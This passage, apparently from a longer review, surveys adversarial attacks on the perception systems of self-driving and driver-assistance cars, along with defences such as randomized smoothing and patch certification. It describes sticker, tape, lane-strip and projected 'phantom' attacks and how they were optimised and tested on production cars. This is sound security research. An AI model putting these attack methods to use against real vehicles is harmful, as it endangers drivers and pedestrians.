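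The agents' failures do not show that the remaining defences are sound. In an earlier version of the study by Carlini and colleagues, the best agent, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ran 31 of the 51 implementations in the required form, obtained usable gradients for 22 and broke 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of a programming library, because the models kept calling functions that the old version lacked. These are software problems, and later models handled them better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13% of the real defences, and Claude Opus 4 broke 30%. The models tested in the earlier version cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. These results come from 2025, so agents can probably break a larger share today.

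Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that some broken implementations may have been poor versions of their defences. Quick attacks are still useful to defenders, who can run them before publishing a defence or installing it in a machine. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a tool that automates some routine checks. The tool flags a defence when black-box and white-box attacks give suspiciously different results, as Athalye and colleagues recommended, and measures resistance to several kinds of input change. Its designers tested it on ten networks from RobustBench.

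Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, built a detector that warns a self-driving system when someone is interfering with its cameras. It looks for disagreements between cameras with overlapping views and between successive frames. In simulation, the attacks cut the driving score by up to 99%. This score combines distance completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. Sahu and colleagues reported that their detector outperformed earlier ones. They accept that an attacker who has studied a detector could adapt an attack to evade it, but argue that this may require too much computation and knowledge to be practical against a moving car.

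This point is reasonable for attacks that must be computed in real time, but weaker for a pattern prepared in advance, because the attacker can spend weeks working on a copy of the detector. The detector also learned to recognise the same three kinds of attack that it faced in the main test, and defences of the 2010s failed most often against attacks their designers had not included.

### A guarantee from random noise

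Testing can show only that particular attacks fail. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change to the input within a stated size will alter the network's answer, whatever method the attacker uses. Early methods for obtaining this guarantee worked only on small networks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) improved a method that works for networks of any size because it uses only their outputs.

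The method makes many copies of the image and adds different random noise to each. The noise in every pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The network classifies all the copies, and the system gives the most common answer. Let pA be the probability that the network gives the leading answer on a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the system's answer cannot change as long as the attacker's alteration is smaller than

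R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The size of an alteration here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, with a fraction p of the area under the curve to its left.

Suppose that σ = 0.5 and that the network labels 99% of the noisy copies "stop sign" and 1% "speed limit sign". Then pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. This gives

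R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16

Altering the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies without changing its shape. In the worst case for the defender, a flat boundary separates the copies labelled "stop sign" from the rest, and the attacker pushes the cloud straight towards it. Since 99% of the cloud starts on the "stop sign" side, its centre is 2.33 standard deviations from the boundary, or 2.33 × 0.5 ≈ 1.16. "Stop sign" keeps its majority until the centre reaches the boundary. Cohen and colleagues proved that these probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

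An alteration of size 1.16 is small for a whole photograph. If the attacker changes all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 image equally, each can change by 1.16/√150,528 ≈ 0.003, or about 0.8 of a brightness level on the 0–255 scale. The usual limit in attack research, 8/255 per value, is about ten times as large. Better classification of the noisy copies extends the radius only a little, from 1.16 to about 1.55 if pA rises to 99.9% and pB falls to 0.1%.

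More noise increases the radius directly, but it also makes objects harder for the network to recognise. At σ = 0.5, the typical noise is half the difference between black and white. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee correct answers for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. These systems classified 67%, 57% and 44% of unaltered images correctly, respectively.

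The method also has practical limits. Nobody can calculate pA and pB exactly for a neural network, so the system estimates them from a sample of noisy copies, and the guarantee holds with a chosen high probability. Classifying many copies of every camera frame takes time that a moving car may not have. The guarantee also covers only alterations smaller than R. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, describes an attack that makes larger changes which are still hard to see, so that the system gives a wrong answer and certifies it. The theorem still holds, because the certificate guarantees only that small further changes to the altered image will not change the answer, but an operator who took the certificate as a sign of correctness would be misled.

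### Guarantees against patches

A patch can completely change the pixels it covers, far beyond any certified radius, but certified defences against patches make use of the fact that it leaves the rest of the image unchanged.

One defence against adversarial patches has the network classify narrow strips of an image separately and then uses the most common label. For an image 224 pixels wide, the network classifies 224 vertical strips, each 25 pixels wide and starting at a different column (strips wrap around at the edge). A patch 32 pixels wide can touch at most 32 + 25 − 1 = 56 of the strips. In the worst case, it moves 56 votes from the right label to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 112. If the right label leads by more than 112 votes, no patch of that width can change the result. This defence lowers the network's ordinary accuracy, because the network has to recognise objects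 from strips about a ninth as wide as the image.

Another approach covers part of the image with a blank mask large enough to hide the patch, and repeats this at enough positions that at least one mask hides the patch wherever it is. Suppose the network would classify the clean image correctly with any two of these masks in place. When a patch is present, the mask that hides it produces the right answer, and adding a second mask anywhere does not change that answer. If the first mask leaves the patch exposed and the network gives a wrong answer, adding the mask that hides the patch corrects it. The system can therefore identify the right answer by checking whether any second mask changes it. Each run uses most of the image, but each decision requires many runs of the network.

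Both guarantees require the designer to assume a maximum patch size, and these versions also assume a single patch. Both apply to classifiers. Object detectors are harder to protect because a patch may make them return no box.

### How far the defences have come

The RobustBench leaderboard is the best record of progress in resisting small changes to the whole image. It ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes white-box and black-box methods. The organisers also accept results from adaptive attacks, because designers might otherwise tune their defences to AutoAttack. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, describes this as a precaution against overestimating robustness.

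| Networks | Budget | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, normal training | 8/255 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 8/255 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, leading entry in 2026 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, leading entry in 2026 | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, average of 30 networks | 4/255 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

Bartoldson and colleagues produced the leading CIFAR-10 network by scaling up adversarial training, with 300 million synthetic images. The gain in robustness since 2017 has survived years of attempts to break it. An attacker raises the error rate of the normally trained network in the table from 5% to 100%, or about nineteenfold, while the leading network's error rate rises from 6% to 26%, about fourfold. In the ICRC's terms, deception still amplifies the reliability problem, but much less than it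 did.

The gain shrinks as the task gets harder. CIFAR-100 has 100 categories instead of ten, and the best network on RobustBench gets fewer than half of the attacked images right. Progress at the top has also slowed. The leading CIFAR-10 entry dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed it first in June 2026. MeanSparse, another 2024 entry, added an operation to the same network and scored 75.28% under AutoAttack. Under an adaptive attack it fell to 73.10%, slightly below the original network. Bunzel nevertheless cited the higher figure in July 2026 and called MeanSparse the most robust network on CIFAR-10.

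Bartoldson and colleagues describe the problem as "still unsolved" and doubt that more computing power will solve it. They trained networks of many sizes on varying amounts of data and extrapolated that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. Their own network used a little over 10²¹ operations. An extrapolation across nine orders of magnitude is very uncertain, and better training methods could change the result.

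About 90% accuracy on attacked images may be the most anyone should expect. In a small study, researchers showed people images that had fooled the leading network and estimated that human accuracy on attacked images would be around 90%. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and a change of 8/255 in every pixel value sometimes makes a picture no longer fit its original label. Part of the gap between the network's 74% and 100% therefore comes from the test, but the network is still about 16 points below the human estimate.

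Nobody can build a network that resists deception in general, but existing defences do help. Adversarial training reliably reduces errors from small changes, and certified methods exclude some errors altogether. Each result, however, applies only to changes within limits that the researchers chose. Athalye and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that training against one kind of change gives only limited protection against others. A sticker on a road sign, for example, can turn white pixels black over part of the image. RobustBench scores do not cover that case, and the patch guarantees cover it only up to the patch size their designers assumed.

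## Altered traffic signs, in the laboratory and on commercial cars

As a car approaches a road sign, its camera records the sign many times a second, at increasing size, from changing angles and in whatever light there is. If someone sticks a printed pattern on the sign, the printer has already shifted the pattern's colours slightly, and the camera adds noise. By 2017 several teams had found that minor changes of this kind often made standard adversarial images ineffective, so machines that rely on cameras seemed fairly safe in practice.

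### One pattern for many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed that this protection was weak. An ordinary gradient attack searches for the altered image x′ to which the network gives a chosen wrong label y with the highest probability. They searched instead for an image that works well on average over many simulated views:

maximise over x′ the average over t of [ log P(y | t(x′)) − λ·d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

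Each t is one way the image might change before it reaches the network, such as a rotation, a change of size, dimmer light or camera noise. P(y | t(x′)) is the probability that the network gives to the wrong label for that view. The second term makes the pattern less noticeable. In this term, d measures how different the altered and original images look to people, and λ sets the weight given to that difference. At every step the program draws new random views, calculates the gradient for each and adjusts the pattern in the average direction. A detail that helps the attack only from straight ahead adds little to this average, so the finished pattern depends on details that help from most positions.

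For a solid object, each view is a computer rendering of the object with the pattern on its surface. The team used these renderings to make a 3D-printed turtle that Inception-v3, a standard classifier, would label "rifle", a randomly chosen target. When they photographed the turtle from 100 viewpoints, the classifier labelled 82 of the photographs "rifle", gave 16 another wrong label and recognised a turtle in 2. It recognised an unaltered copy every time. A printed baseball designed to be labelled "espresso" was less effective, with 59 photographs labelled as intended and 10 labelled correctly.

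The alteration to a sign has to be larger to fool the network from a wider range of views. Physical attacks therefore tend to be visible, and the attacker relies on people finding the pattern harmless. The team also had full knowledge of the network, which nobody outside the manufacturer has for a commercial car.

### Stickers on a stop sign

The best-known attack on a road sign dates from the same year. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) also optimised their attack over many views, but they included real photographs of signs at different distances and angles because simulations can miss physical effects. They changed only the surface of the sign, since an attacker cannot control what stands behind it, and favoured colours that a printer can reproduce. A passer-by could mistake the resulting black and white stickers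 for graffiti.

The team attacked two research classifiers that it had built. One recognised 17 common American signs with 91% accuracy. The other, trained on a German collection in which the team had replaced the stop signs with American ones, was 95.7% accurate. Neither came from a car, and the team knew the internal values of both.

In stationary tests, the team photographed a real stop sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. When the sign had stickers on it, the first classifier labelled it "speed limit 45" in all 15 cases, and the second labelled it "speed limit 80" in 12. The team then drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles per hour with a smartphone mounted on the car and classified every tenth frame of the video. The stickers caused the intended misclassification in 84.8% of those frames for the first classifier and 87.5% for the second. Both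 classifiers reliably recognised the sign without stickers.

Eykholt and colleagues made the attack easier by cropping the sign out of each picture by hand, so the classifier always received a neatly framed sign. When they cropped the pictures semi-randomly, the two classifiers gave the intended wrong answer in only 70% and 60% of cases, although they still gave some wrong answer in 90% and 100%. In a moving car, an object detector first has to find the sign in the whole scene, and *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the stickers did not work on detectors. By December 2017, Eykholt and colleagues had an improved version that misled YOLO, a widely used family of detectors.

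### Tape on a speed limit sign

Researchers at the security company McAfee tested altered signs on production cars in 2020. They first repeated the academic work on their own webcam-connected classifier, using stickers to make it read a 35 mph sign as 45 mph. They then showed the stickered sign to two 2016 Teslas with Mobileye cameras, a Model S and a Model X. The cars displayed a limit of 85 mph.

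The researchers removed the stickers one by one to find out how much of the pattern the attack needed. The misreading persisted even when only one short strip of black tape was left on the figure 3. Unlike the invisible noise used in laboratory attacks, this change was visible and required no gradient calculation. A person can see why a 3 with an extra stroke might resemble an 8, though many people who saw the sign did not notice the alteration. A worn or badly repaired sign could conceivably cause the same error.

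The tape also affected how the car drove. On these models, a driver could double-tap a lever to set the cruise control to the limit that the camera had read. When the tester did so, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and he braked well before it got there. The car sped up only after the driver accepted a displayed limit that he could have checked against the road.

McAfee told both companies about the problem in autumn 2019. Neither announced plans to change the existing system, though Mobileye said that newer versions fixed the problem. In what McAfee called very limited testing, a 2020 car with the latest Mobileye camera did not misread the sign. Tesla's newest cars no longer used Mobileye cameras. Fortune (2020) quoted an industry reply that autonomous vehicles would not rely on sensing alone and would check the camera against other data, such as crowd-sourced maps. If manufacturers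 install such a check, it would be a sensible defence against a camera reading an 85 mph limit on a 35 mph road.

### Where the errors fall

The camera in McAfee's test misread the sign consistently, but most attacks on detectors work in only some frames, and the average success rate doesn't show which ones. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, the 2023 study in which attacks on stop signs failed against a complete driving system, provides the detail needed to explain that failure.

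The researchers printed stop signs carrying several published attacks meant to hide the sign from object detectors. They filmed each sign on a real road from 45 metres away down to 4 and measured how often each detector missed it in nine bands of distance. They then fed these rates into a simulated car with tracking, planning and control software, and ran it ten times at each of several speeds between 25 and 35 miles per hour. Eykholt and colleagues' method had the highest success rate against a detector alone, hiding the sign from an older YOLO model 71.2% of the time. At speeds where the simulated car stopped reliably for a clean sign, it also stopped for every altered one.

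The 71.2% figure is a poor measure of the stickers' effect, because beyond 20 metres this detector did not recognise an unaltered stop sign either. Five of the nine distance bands therefore counted as almost complete successes even though the stickers had changed nothing. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector recognised the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one. The stickers reduced detection only at less than 10 metres, by which time the tracking software had already registered the sign.

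To make the car run a stop sign, an attack has to hide the sign from the detector long enough for the tracking software to drop it, then keep it hidden until the car is too close to brake in time. When the researchers redesigned the attacks around the distances at which the sign must stay hidden, the attacks succeeded in about 70% of runs on average. One redesigned attack succeeded in 10% of runs at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph and 100% at 35 mph, because a faster car has to start braking from farther away, where the sign appears smaller and is easier to hide.

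The original attacks failed completely partly because of how the simulated car was set up. With other published tracking and braking settings, one of these attacks caused violations in about 18% of runs at 35 mph, even without the redesign. In a separate test of an older T-shirt pattern intended to hide its wearer, collisions occurred in seven of nine combinations of detector and speed.

### Four production cars

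Simulations don't establish how altered signs affect cars that people can buy, and the few earlier academic papers that tried their sign attacks on a real car each tested a single model. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four models, using borrowed or rented cars. They list five possible models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, all from model years 2023 or 2024) but don't say which four they used. Car 1 recognised stop signs, car 2 recognised stop signs and speed limits, and cars 3 and 4 recognised speed limits, giving five sign-reading functions in total.

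The team tested hiding attacks, which aim to stop the car from registering a real sign, something a vandal could also do by removing it. They chose three methods that had already transferred from one network to another in physical tests: Eykholt and colleagues' method, known as RP2, and two later ones called SIB and FTE. None of the original code was public, so the team rebuilt all three with advice from their inventors. They computed each attack on two substitute networks, which made six versions for each of the five functions, or 30 combinations. They drove each car past each sign three times at 5 miles per hour, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver would need it.

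Two of the 30 combinations worked, and both made car 2 miss the stop sign in all three runs. That car read every altered speed limit sign correctly, and no attack worked on the other three cars. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research networks.

Those earlier rates did not predict which attacks would succeed here. FTE had the highest rate, 89.8%, and had previously misled an unidentified commercial car, but it failed in every combination tested. RP2 had the lowest rate, 18.9%, yet produced one of the two successes. Wang and colleagues could not explain why car 2's stop-sign function was so much weaker than the research networks, because they had no access to its software. They suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned it to avoid false alarms, or that newer designs take a long time to reach production.

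The difference between the two cars supports the ICRC's argument better than the low average does. Car 2 recognised the clean stop sign three times out of three, as car 1 did, so an ordinary test would have rated their sign recognition equally reliable. With certain stickers on the sign, car 2 missed it every time and car 1 never did. A buyer could not have predicted this from the brand, the car's performance on clean signs or the published research.

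The test included only three runs per combination, although the three runs for each combination always gave the same result. The team estimates that its findings cover at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023, but this figure counts every car sold by five brands after testing only one model from each. Maps did not help the cars, because the team had just put the signs up on a roof and no map showed them. For 12 of the 13 leading brands that offered sign recognition, including all those tested, the team found no indication in manuals or on websites that the cars used anything besides the camera, although the industry had promised cross-checking in 2020.

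### How cars remember signs

While looking for the cause of the low success rate, Wang and colleagues found that many cars store the signs they have detected. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had stood. Cars 2, 3 and 4 still responded in every run as though the sign were there. Ordinary tracking software keeps a lost object for about three seconds at most, but these cars kept the sign until they had passed its location, however long that took. Car 1 did not keep the sign in this way.

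Such a memory makes hiding a sign harder and faking one easier. If a car has m separate chances to register a sign as it approaches, and an attack succeeds at each chance with probability f, a hiding attack works with probability fᵐ. It has to succeed every time, because a single detection puts the real sign into memory. An appearing attack, which makes the car detect a false sign, has to succeed only once, so it works with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ. If f is 50% and m is 5, the hiding attack works 3.1% of the time and the appearing attack 96.9%. The usual practice of averaging over frames would give both a score of 50%.

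The team turned this into two metrics, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks, which allow the success rate to vary with distance:

SysHA = f₁ᵏ × f₂ᵏ × … × fₙᵏ

SysAA = 1 − (1 − f₁)ᵏ × (1 − f₂)ᵏ × … × (1 − fₙ)ᵏ

where k = d/(nvt)

Here f₁ to fₙ are the success rates in n bands of distance, d is the distance from which the car can normally detect the sign, v is the car's speed, and t is the time it needs to register a sign. The car travels vt in that time, so it has d/(vt) chances to register the sign in all and k chances in each band. The next table gives the first metric for the three hiding attacks on stop signs, averaged over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and over values of t up to one second.

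| Attack | Known network: average over frames | Known network: SysHA | Six other networks: average over frames | Six other networks: SysHA | Successes on production cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% | 0 of 10 |

The SysHA values for unfamiliar networks average 12.6%, much closer than the frame averages to the 6.67% measured on real cars. For false signs, the system-level values are higher than the frame averages instead of lower. The version of SIB that makes false signs appear had a SysAA of 87.6% on the known network and 64.2% on the others. The metrics can also change which improvements seem worthwhile. One refinement raised an appearing attack's frame average by 22%, but its SysAA only rose from 98.2% to 100%.

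However, sign memory cannot fully explain why attacks failed on production cars. All six failed on Car 1, which had no such memory, and the only car that missed a sign was Car 2, which had one. The formulas also multiply the chances together as if they were independent, but consecutive frames look much alike, so a detector that misses a sign in one will often miss it in the next. SysHA therefore probably underestimates hiding attacks, especially when t is as short as a single frame.

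For a similar reason, the low speed of the road test may mean that the 6.67% understates how well hiding attacks would work on a real street. A car that first detects a sign at 50 metres takes about 22 seconds to reach it at 5 mph, the test speed, but under 4 seconds at 30 mph. By the team's formula, the cars on the roof had six times as many chances to register each sign as they would have had at 30 mph.

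### False signs on production cars since 2025

The formulas imply that attackers should prefer false signs, and newer work on production cars supports this. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the four-car study, used an AI image generator to produce pictures that look like street art or a logo but that detectors classify as a particular sign. Someone could display such a picture on a billboard, the back of a lorry or a T-shirt without touching any real sign.

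The method exploits a difference in the features people and networks rely on to recognise a sign. The team generated stop-sign pictures with one feature missing and asked 100 people whether they saw a stop sign. Without the lettering, only 19% did, but the detector still detected one in 82% of the images. Its detection rate was lower without the octagonal shape (62%) or the red colour (69%). The network can therefore detect a stop sign in a picture that has roughly the right shape and colour but no readable text, which most people would take for decoration.

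Ma and colleagues tested their pictures on two unnamed production cars from leading brands, without knowledge of the cars' networks. They drove past each picture ten times in daylight, with the picture in front of the car or to one side, and cleared the car's sign memory between runs. In 97% of the runs, the display showed the false sign, either a 5 km/h limit or a warning of children crossing. Earlier hiding attacks had a success rate of 6.67% on four other cars. The different goal probably explains much of that gap, since a false sign has to register only once, though the newer pictures also transferred well between research detectors.

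An observer in the back seat judged success by watching the display, so the 97% is the rate of false readings, not of wrong manoeuvres. The team tested the effect on driving in a simulator, where a false stop sign made the car stop unnecessarily in all ten runs, while three comparison patterns from older methods never made it stop. The detector registered the older patterns only at close range, too late for the car to respond, but registered the new ones from up to 30 metres away. The pictures were still somewhat conspicuous. In a survey of 121 people, 21% took them for a real sign, and only 41% thought such an image likely to appear in daily life.

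Hiding attacks have improved more modestly. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) optimised one patch against two detectors at once so that it would transfer better to others. They measured its effect by average precision, which falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. Across three research detectors, one of which was not used to design the patch, it lowered the score to 28.3%, compared with 54.2% for a plain grey patch and 32.1% for the best previous design. They did not test it on a production car.

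Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026) reported in August that Flock's roadside surveillance cameras could not recognize a Toyota in a patterned wrap as a car. *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (Tsui, 2026) makes the narrower claim that security researcher Bill Swearingen's patterns, used on car wraps and clothing, can hinder some surveillance algorithms. One wrapped car is not enough to establish a failure rate, and Flock's cameras monitor traffic and do not control vehicles.

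## False lane markings and projected images on the road

Many cars now on sale steer and brake by themselves while a driver watches the road. In this human-on-the-loop arrangement, the driver is the last defence against software errors. A misread speed limit usually leaves time to respond, as it did for McAfee's tester, who braked well before his car reached 85 mph. The driver has less time when the car misjudges where the lane runs, which affects the steering within a fraction of a second, or when it detects an image of a pedestrian, which can trigger the brakes.

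### Stickers at a junction

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes tests of Autosteer, the Tesla function that keeps a car in its lane. The team first tried to make the car miss a real lane line. It succeeded by altering the camera image in software, but on an actual road it needed patches around the line so conspicuous that it expected any driver to notice them. The team concluded that Tesla's lane recognition was robust, and suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly hidden lines.

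A network that can complete a worn lane line may also detect a line where there is hardly any marking. When researchers added three tiny squares to a camera image, the network detected a lane with high confidence. They then put a few small stickers on the ground at a junction. The network identified the stickers as a continuation of the lane's edge, and the car followed them across the junction into the oncoming lane. The car steered using only the camera's lane recognition. A system that also checked the direction of traffic in that lane could have rejected the false line.

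In a reply that Tencent Keen Security Lab published with its findings, Tesla called the test "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to. Whether a driver could do so in time depends on how quickly the car leaves its lane, which Keen Lab did not report. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on Twitter, "Solid work by Keen, as usual", according to Iris Deng of the South China Morning Post. Tencent was a Tesla shareholder.

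### How a bent lane turns the wheel

Lane-centring software finds the lane lines in each camera frame, plots a path midway between them and steers along it. A single bad frame has almost no effect. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) calculated this effect for OpenPilot, open-source driver-assistance software that owners can install in more than 80 models of car. OpenPilot limits steering changes to 0.25° every hundredth of a second, so even if one frame calls for a 90° turn, a car at 45 mph moves sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres before the next frame.

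If the detected lane stays bent for many frames, the effects accumulate. The angle of the front wheels grows in proportion to time, the car's change of heading grows with the square of time, and its sideways movement grows with the cube. For small angles, and with the wheels turning at a constant rate, the sideways movement is approximately

y = v²rt³/(6L)

where v is the car's speed, r the rate at which the front wheels turn, t the time and L the distance between the front and rear axles. Take a car at 45 mph with 2.7 metres between its axles, whose steering wheel turns 15 times as far as its front wheels. At OpenPilot's limit, it moves less than a millimetre sideways in the first tenth of a second, 9 centimetres in half a second and 73 centimetres in a full second. By Sato and colleagues' estimate, a typical car in the middle of its lane crosses the line after 73.5 centimetres on an American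 highway and 28.5 on a local road.

This feedback also makes the attack harder to design. As the car drifts left, its camera records the road from further left, so a pattern that works only from the middle of the lane stops working and the software steers the car back. Sato and colleagues therefore predicted the car's path for each version of the pattern, redrew the camera frames as they would look from that path, and adjusted the pattern to keep bending the detected lane. The final pattern looked like pale dirt on a strip of repaired asphalt, with the real lane lines still visible.

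Researchers tested patterned strips on the road in simulation, using 40 ten-second recordings of real drives, half on highways and half on local roads. They tried to push the car left and then right in each. The faintest pattern took the simulated car out of its lane in 97.5% of these 80 cases, and two stronger ones did so every time. The strips were large, 5.4 metres wide and 24 to 36 metres long. A 12-metre strip worked in 66% of cases, and most of this success came from allowing for the car's own movement. A pattern optimised for many camera positions without allowing for that movement never worked at that length, and painted false lane lines worked in 2.5% of cases.

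### Less than a second to react

In the successful attacks, the car left its lane after 0.9 seconds on average. Sato and colleagues compare this with 2.5 seconds, which they give as the average time a driver takes to react to a hazard. American road designers use the same figure as a cautious allowance that covers about nine drivers in ten, so an alert driver with both hands on the wheel may well react faster. But even this driver is at a disadvantage, because the drift grows with the cube of time and is slight at first. In the example above, the car drifts only 9 centimetres in the first half second and another 64 in the next.

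The driver might also notice the strip itself, but in a survey of 100 people, fewer than 15% said they would take over if they saw either of the two fainter patterns 2.5 seconds before the car would leave its lane. Tesla was right that a driver can override the steering at any time, but one who sees no reason to until the car swerves may act too late.

Sato and colleagues tested other safety features on a 2019 Toyota Camry running OpenPilot at about 28 mph, with cardboard boxes placed just outside the lane. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs under attack and in none of the ten runs without it. The lane-departure warning did not activate because it used the same mistaken lane detection as the steering. The collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and Toyota's automatic emergency braking never engaged. According to the manual, this braking engages only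 when a collision is extremely likely. Cardboard boxes are also an unusual obstacle, and the braking might have responded differently to a car or a person.

In the Camry test, the researchers fed the false lane lines directly into the car's software instead of placing a patterned strip on the road, for safety and because they had no private test track. They tested the printed pattern separately, on a one-twelfth-scale model road with OpenPilot's real camera. In that test, the software output a steering angle of 24.5° to the left, close to the predicted 23.4°. Each part of the attack worked in its own test, but the researchers did not try the whole attack on a full-size road. They also tested only OpenPilot. Patterns made for one version of its lane-detection network worked on other versions 63% of the time on average, but the results do not establish how the patterns would affect a Tesla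 or a Cadillac.

### Pictures that pass for people

People do not normally mistake a photograph of a pedestrian on an advertisement for a real person. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) found that two commercial advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS) could make this kind of mistake. They call a flat image, either projected or shown on a screen, a "phantom" when such a system treats it as a real object.

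On a closed road, researchers projected a picture of a pedestrian in front of a Tesla Model X with its cruise control set to 18 mph, and the car braked to 14 mph. In another test, they inserted a stop sign for half a second into an advertisement on a screen that stood in for a digital billboard, and the Tesla stopped in the middle of the road. They also reported a stop in response to a sign that lasted an eighth of a second. In a separate test with the car standing still, the Tesla recognised every projected sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds. The researchers also tested a Mobileye 630, which warns the driver but does not control the car, and it gave false notifications. An earlier version of *Phantom of the ADAS* reported that phantoms could also make a car steer into the oncoming lane.

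A phantom can fool a detector without a carefully calculated pattern because it has the outline, colours and proportions of the object it imitates. The detector learned to match these features from pictures of real people and signs. Its training data had no projections labelled as fake, so training did not teach it to distinguish a person from a picture of one. Phantoms do not fit well with the usual description of adversarial inputs as changes that fool a network but not a person, because the network correctly identifies what the picture shows and only fails to recognise that it is a picture.

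The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, neither of which detects an image on tarmac. Nassi and colleagues think it braked anyway because of a "better safe than sorry" policy of trusting the camera when the other sensors find nothing. They inferred this from the car's behaviour, without confirmation from Tesla. Such a policy would be reasonable, since a car that waited for radar to confirm every pedestrian would hit some that the radar missed. But under this policy, adding sensors does not protect the car from a false obstacle that only one of them detects.

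Their countermeasure uses only the camera. Four small networks each check one property of a detected sign: whether it is unusually bright, whether its surface looks like brick or leaves, whether a sign belongs in that place, and whether the scene has depth as the car moves past it. A fifth network combines their outputs. The system recognised 99.4% of the phantoms in the test when its threshold was set so that it rejected no real signs. Across seven sign detectors, it cut the average success rate of phantom attacks from about 90% to under 1%.

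These results come from road signs filmed at night, with phantoms on nine surfaces, so they do not show how well the system would spot a projected pedestrian or a sign on a bright screen by day. The combined system also resisted eight standard white-box attacks much better than any of its parts did. The history of image defences suggests that resistance to standard attacks is weak evidence of resistance to an attack designed for this particular system.

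Monitoring a car's computing load would not reveal a projected image. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, projected false lane lines in front of a small indoor robot car. The projection clearly changed the robot's steering but hardly affected its frame rate or processing time. By contrast, an iterated attack that altered each image on board overloaded the processor and cut the frame rate by 68.5%. The robot had one camera and no defences, and it travelled at 1 to 2 metres per second, so the size of its steering error has little bearing on road cars. The finding that computing load hardly changed should apply more generally, because the software is still processing an ordinary image.

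### The painted wall

A picture of open road can also hide a real obstacle. In March 2025 Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer who makes science videos, drove a Tesla Model Y at a polystyrene wall painted to look like the road behind it. The car broke through the wall at about 40 mph. A Lexus with a LiDAR system from Luminar stopped in front of the wall.

Some viewers disputed the test because Rober had used Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, instead of the more advanced one that Tesla sells as Full Self-Driving. The footage also showed Autopilot switching off a fraction of a second before the impact, which led some viewers to suspect that Rober had disengaged it. He denied this and released more footage. Autopilot had still failed to brake for the wall by then, so the disengagement matters less than the choice of software. Others objected to Luminar's part in the test because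 the company stood to gain from the result.

Kyle Paul, another video maker, soon repeated the test with Full Self-Driving. A Model Y with Tesla's older computer and cameras did not react to his wall, and he had to brake. A Cybertruck with newer hardware and software detected the wall and stopped. The cars differed in too many ways to identify the cause, and a few runs at one wall are not enough to estimate a failure rate. The tests do show that the older software alone could not explain Rober's crash. They also show that two cars running systems with the same name can respond differently to the same deception, so a driver who had seen the Cybertruck stop would have wrongly expected the Model Y to stop too.

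### Deception over a whole drive

Many studies still don't test the full loop of sensing and acting, because the network's output never controls the car. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran three path-predicting networks in a moving Audi Q8 and slightly altered the numbers that described the car's surroundings. The endpoints of the predicted paths were up to about 8 metres from the correct ones. Because the predictions never steered the Audi, the study does not show whether the car would have swerved or corrected itself a moment later.

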